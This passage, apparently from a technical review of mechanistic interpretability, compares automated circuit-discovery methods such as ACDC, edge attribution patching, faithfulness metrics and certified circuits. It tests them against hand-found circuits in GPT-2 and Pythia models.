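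Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest of which is tiny by current standards. The computing time required limited how many thresholds and repeated runs they could try. They also had to use a newer implementation of ACDC because the original code failed on Pythia models in their early tests.

### What the researcher still has to do

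ACDC returns only a list of edges, so the researcher has to work out what each part does. For the war sentences, Hanna and colleagues converted each part's output into scores for possible next words. The heads that pick out the "17" raised the score of the start year, while MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of later years. MLP 11 raised the scores of roughly the next 50 years, which may limit how long the predicted event lasts. MLP 8 mainly passed information to the other MLPs.

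Even a convincing label can overstate what a circuit does. When a prompt gave the year an event ended and required the year it started, GPT-2 Small used the same circuit and still predicted a later year. The circuit computes "greater than" in sentences of this general form, whether or not a later year is correct.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes how to test such explanations by replacing values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, then checking whether the behaviour persists. ACDC applies the same idea many times to a much simpler hypothesis, that one more edge does not matter.

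In an early study of gendered pronouns, Chris Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to suggest an explanation that they then tested by other means. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". Their corrupted prompts began with "That person" instead of a name. They used 100 examples and a τ of 0.05, and gave the important words separate nodes.

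The node with the most incoming edges was MLP 7 at the word "is". This was surprising because "is" carries no information about gender. The circuit suggested that two attention heads copy information from the name to the position of "is", where MLP 7 processes it. Two later heads then retrieve the result to predict the pronoun.

Mathwin and colleagues checked this account by running the model without patching. The two earlier heads did attend to the name, and the two later ones attended to "is". Further patching experiments along the route also suggested that the pathway through "is" matters.

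These checks support the route, but they do not show that every part of the circuit responds to gender. Replacing "Dave" with "That person" removes the name as well as the gender, so ACDC may also have kept parts that only detect whether the sentence contains a name. Repeating the search with "Sarah" in the corrupted prompt would help separate those parts from the ones that respond to gender.

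## How to tell whether the recovered circuit is right

Mathwin and colleagues checked one pronoun pathway by hand, which does not show how often ACDC gets a circuit right. For a more general test, Conmy and colleagues asked whether each method finds the parts that carry out the behaviour and whether it leaves out the parts that don't. A useful method has to do well on both, because keeping every edge would satisfy the first criterion and keeping none would satisfy the second.

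### The 2023 tests

Conmy and colleagues treated circuits that researchers had found by hand as correct. The true-positive rate is the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that a method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Plotting one rate against the other over many thresholds gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for chance.

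They compared ACDC with two older methods, adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the model it can switch off, with a penalty for keeping too many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks parts by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the result and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

| Task | Search metric | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
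|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task's own | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task's own | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Indirect object | Task's own | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

With KL divergence, ACDC ranked first on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours ACDC, because the other two methods select nodes, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit. But ACDC also ranked first when they scored nodes instead of edges.

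ACDC scored lower than both rival methods on Greater-Than and the indirect-object task when each task's own metric was used. Conmy and colleagues assumed the worst case between the thresholds they tested, so a method scores lower if its circuits change abruptly from one threshold to the next. A score below 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that a method did worse than guessing.

The results on the compiled toy programs varied even more. With corrupted values, ACDC scored 0.679 on a program that calculates what proportion of the preceding items are "x", and 0.200 on one that reverses a list. With zeros, it scored 1.000 on both. The paper's main text says that ACDC beat both rivals on the list-reversal program, but this is true only with zeros. In the paper's table for corrupted values, HISP scored highest, at 0.577.

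The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit came from a single run with the task's own metric. It had no false edges and covered all five types of component that Hanna and colleagues had described, but it included only about 26% of the 262 edges in the answer key. This is how the same task and metric could also produce an AUC of 0.461.

### Problems with the answer key

The people who found these circuits by hand mostly reported groups of heads and MLP layers, not complete lists of edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to fill in the missing edges. For the indirect-object task, wherever the original diagram linked two groups, they connected every member of one to every member of the other, which gave 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many connections into the middle attention heads because these would have made up more than half of the reference circuit.

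A handmade circuit can fail to match the model's behaviour, as the docstring key shows. The full model scores the correct variable name 0.48 higher than the wrong ones on average. The 37-edge key alone gives −1.6, so it scores a wrong name above the correct one. ACDC's highest AUC therefore measures agreement with a circuit that can't do the task by itself. A 98-edge circuit that ACDC found using the task's own metric did much better, at 0.32, although most of its edges must count as errors against a 37-edge key.

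A mismatch can also come from errors in the original circuit. For the docstring task, ACDC included a head that was missing from the original eight-head circuit, and the researchers who had found that circuit later added the head because it improved performance. Two of their original heads were irrelevant to the docstring prompts.

Even simple comparisons with the answer key can go wrong. One passage in the ACDC paper's appendix says that the nine-head indirect-object circuit includes previous-token heads, which carry information from one word to the next, but the following subsection says that it doesn't.

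### Searching a scrambled network

Conmy and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. They took a two-layer model that can continue repeated word sequences and shuffled the weights inside its attention heads, which destroys this ability but keeps the model's internal values at about their usual size. They then used each method to search the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduces the original model's predictions. No such circuit should exist, so a method that comes close to finding one is probably producing false circuits.

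All three methods matched the predictions much better on the intact network, which suggests they were detecting something real. But when activations were replaced with zeros, HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the scrambled network, and Subnetwork Probing made some progress with corrupted values too. Conmy and colleagues concluded these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist. The evidence comes from one behaviour in a model with only 305 edges.

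### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC's lead did not last long. In October 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate run for each edge with an estimate:

change in metric ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the value on the edge, L is the metric, and the gradient ∂L/∂e measures how fast L changes with e. If an edge has the value 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect of patching it is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3.

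Two forward runs of the model provide the values, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every edge. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and chooses how many to keep. On GPT-2 Small's finer graph, this replaces up to 32,923 separate tests.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) had the highest AUC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. EAP's formula, when applied to whole nodes, is almost the same as that of an earlier method, HISP, which came last on all three tasks when used with KL divergence.

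EAP ranked edges better than it estimated their effects. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects correlated only weakly with those from real patching (R² = 0.27). The formula assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from the original value to the corrupted one. For several edges the change levelled off, so the formula overestimated their effect. It can also miss an effect completely. In the OR gate from the previous section, the gradient is zero for both inputs, so EAP misses both, whereas ACDC finds one.

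KL divergence causes a similar problem. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used the tasks' own metrics. The same problem seems to affect HISP's KL scores in the table above, so they may deserve little weight.

Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved recovery on the docstring task. Researchers later developed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the original and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

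### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers can check a circuit without comparing it to a reference circuit by measuring its faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. However, the result depends on how they disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit that researchers had found by hand, which had originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Patching edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower when the patched values came from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages over many prompts, and when patching was done at every word instead of only the relevant ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below zero.

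The score even depends on whether you average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But its scores on the separate prompts are 50% and 300%, which average 175%, and it matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit was also faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

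Miller and colleagues also explained ACDC's poor scores of 0.679 and 0.200 on the toy programs, which were due more to the answer key than to ACDC. The key listed the edges that matter when a researcher patches with zeros, but ACDC had searched with corrupted values. The two kinds of patching can give different results for edges that supply only position information, because zeros destroy that information but values from another list can leave it intact. When they used a key that matched the type of patching, ACDC and edge-based versions of both rivals recovered the circuits perfectly.

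Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise these choices with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They fixed the corrupted prompts for four kinds of task: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Larger models were needed because GPT-2 Small got at most 10% right on every task except indirect objects, and there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a task the model can't do.

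MIB defines faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every part patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, then f = 6/8 = 0.75.

The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold. It gives each method two scores. The first is the area under the curve of f, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model. A circuit that leaves out negative heads might reach f = 1.2, which would improve the method's first score and worsen its second.

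Mueller and colleagues found that the best-performing methods were attribution methods (the family that includes EAP) and methods that learn which parts to switch off (as Subnetwork Probing does). Researchers then competed on the benchmark in a shared task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well.

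### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit can be faithful on one set of prompts and still depend on which prompts the researcher chose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search many times with small changes and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

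That is close to what they found when they resampled the prompts. Each new dataset was a random draw from the original one, with some prompts repeated and others missing. Over 100 draws for each task and model, the average index was 0.561. Rewording the prompts or generating new ones of the same kind had a smaller effect, with averages of 0.799 and 0.790 respectively. They tested GPT-2 Small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, and the circuits varied more in the Llama models.

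Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On Greater-Than in one of the Llama models, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, an index of 0.086. Yet the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. A faithfulness test could hardly distinguish the two circuits, although they would suggest quite different explanations.

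Better estimates of each edge's effect would reduce this instability but not remove it. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, by patching it, the effect still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The study did not test ACDC. Méloux and colleagues expect the problem to affect other methods because any search averages over a limited set of prompts and then decides which edges to keep, so a small change in an average can move an edge into or out of the circuit. ACDC's dependence on search order gives some independent support for this. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if at least 100 resampled datasets give an average index above 0.8, though they describe this figure as tentative.

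### Guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses instability by running an existing search 1,000 times, each time with some prompts deleted at random, and keeping only the edges that the search selects often enough. If the runs are too evenly split on an edge, the method treats it as undecided and leaves it out.

Let p be the probability of deleting each prompt and q the share of votes that an edge needs. With 99.9% confidence, the decision on each certified edge then stays the same after any r changes to the dataset, where

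r = log(1.5 − q) / log p, rounded down

A change can add, remove or replace a prompt. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Raising p to 0.9 extends the guarantee to five changes but leaves each search with only about a tenth of the prompts.

Anani and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with EAP-IG as the underlying search. The certified circuit used 12.9% of the model's edges for the indirect-object task, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and 1.0% for Greater-Than, compared with 4%. Accuracy was 100% in every case. The 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because the method can reuse most of the calculations.

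These circuits are smaller but not necessarily easy to read, since 12.9% of a graph with about 32,000 edges is still more than 4,000 edges. The guarantee also covers only stability. If the underlying search consistently makes a mistake, such as missing a backup path, the certified circuit will reproduce it.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a guarantee of faithfulness instead. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a verifier, a program that proves mathematical properties of neural networks, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. The proof covers every input within a small distance of the examples. A second type of proof covers every replacement value that the rest of the network could produce for such inputs. They found that without these guarantees, even tiny changes could make a circuit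 unfaithful.

They also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. A single pass that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, only weakly guarantees this. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a stronger guarantee, but can still leave unnecessary parts. For example, if one part adds 5 to the answer and another subtracts 5, removing either alone would change the answer, so both stay, even though removing both would not change it.

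These proofs are much harder to scale than repeated sampling. Hadad and colleagues tested their method on vision models, and Anani and colleagues point out that it relies on exact verifiers, which restricts it to small networks and simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. The method is not yet practical for checking circuits in a large language model.

### Circuit methods in late 2026

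*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still includes ACDC among the main circuit-finding methods. They credit it with searching directly for a set of edges that preserves the behaviour, but note that it is slow and sensitive to thresholds and search order. EAP is much faster, but its estimates can miss interactions between parts. Methods that learn which edges to remove usually find smaller circuits, but their results can depend on random variation and training settings.

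The survey also covers an approach that changes the parts that make up a circuit as well as how researchers search for it. A whole MLP layer does many things, so knowing that it belongs to a circuit explains little. Researchers can train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of many smaller features that are easier to describe. Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method, then maps how these features influence one another on a single prompt. The map can be easier to interpret, but the substitute only approximates the original layers, so it may leave out some of what the model does.

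Barez and colleagues say that the circuits these methods find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no study for this range. They also say that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. Models often spread a behaviour over several redundant paths, so parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

They are more critical of the research itself, saying that researchers often present hand-picked examples without reporting failures, and that many don't compare their results with simple alternatives, such as a random set of parts. They also say researchers pay more attention to whether an explanation is easy to understand than to whether it is true of the model, which favours persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

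The survey also recommends testing whether a circuit helps people. Volunteers would predict a model's answers to new prompts, some with the explanation and some without, and the difference in accuracy would measure how useful the explanation is. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may mean little to anyone else.
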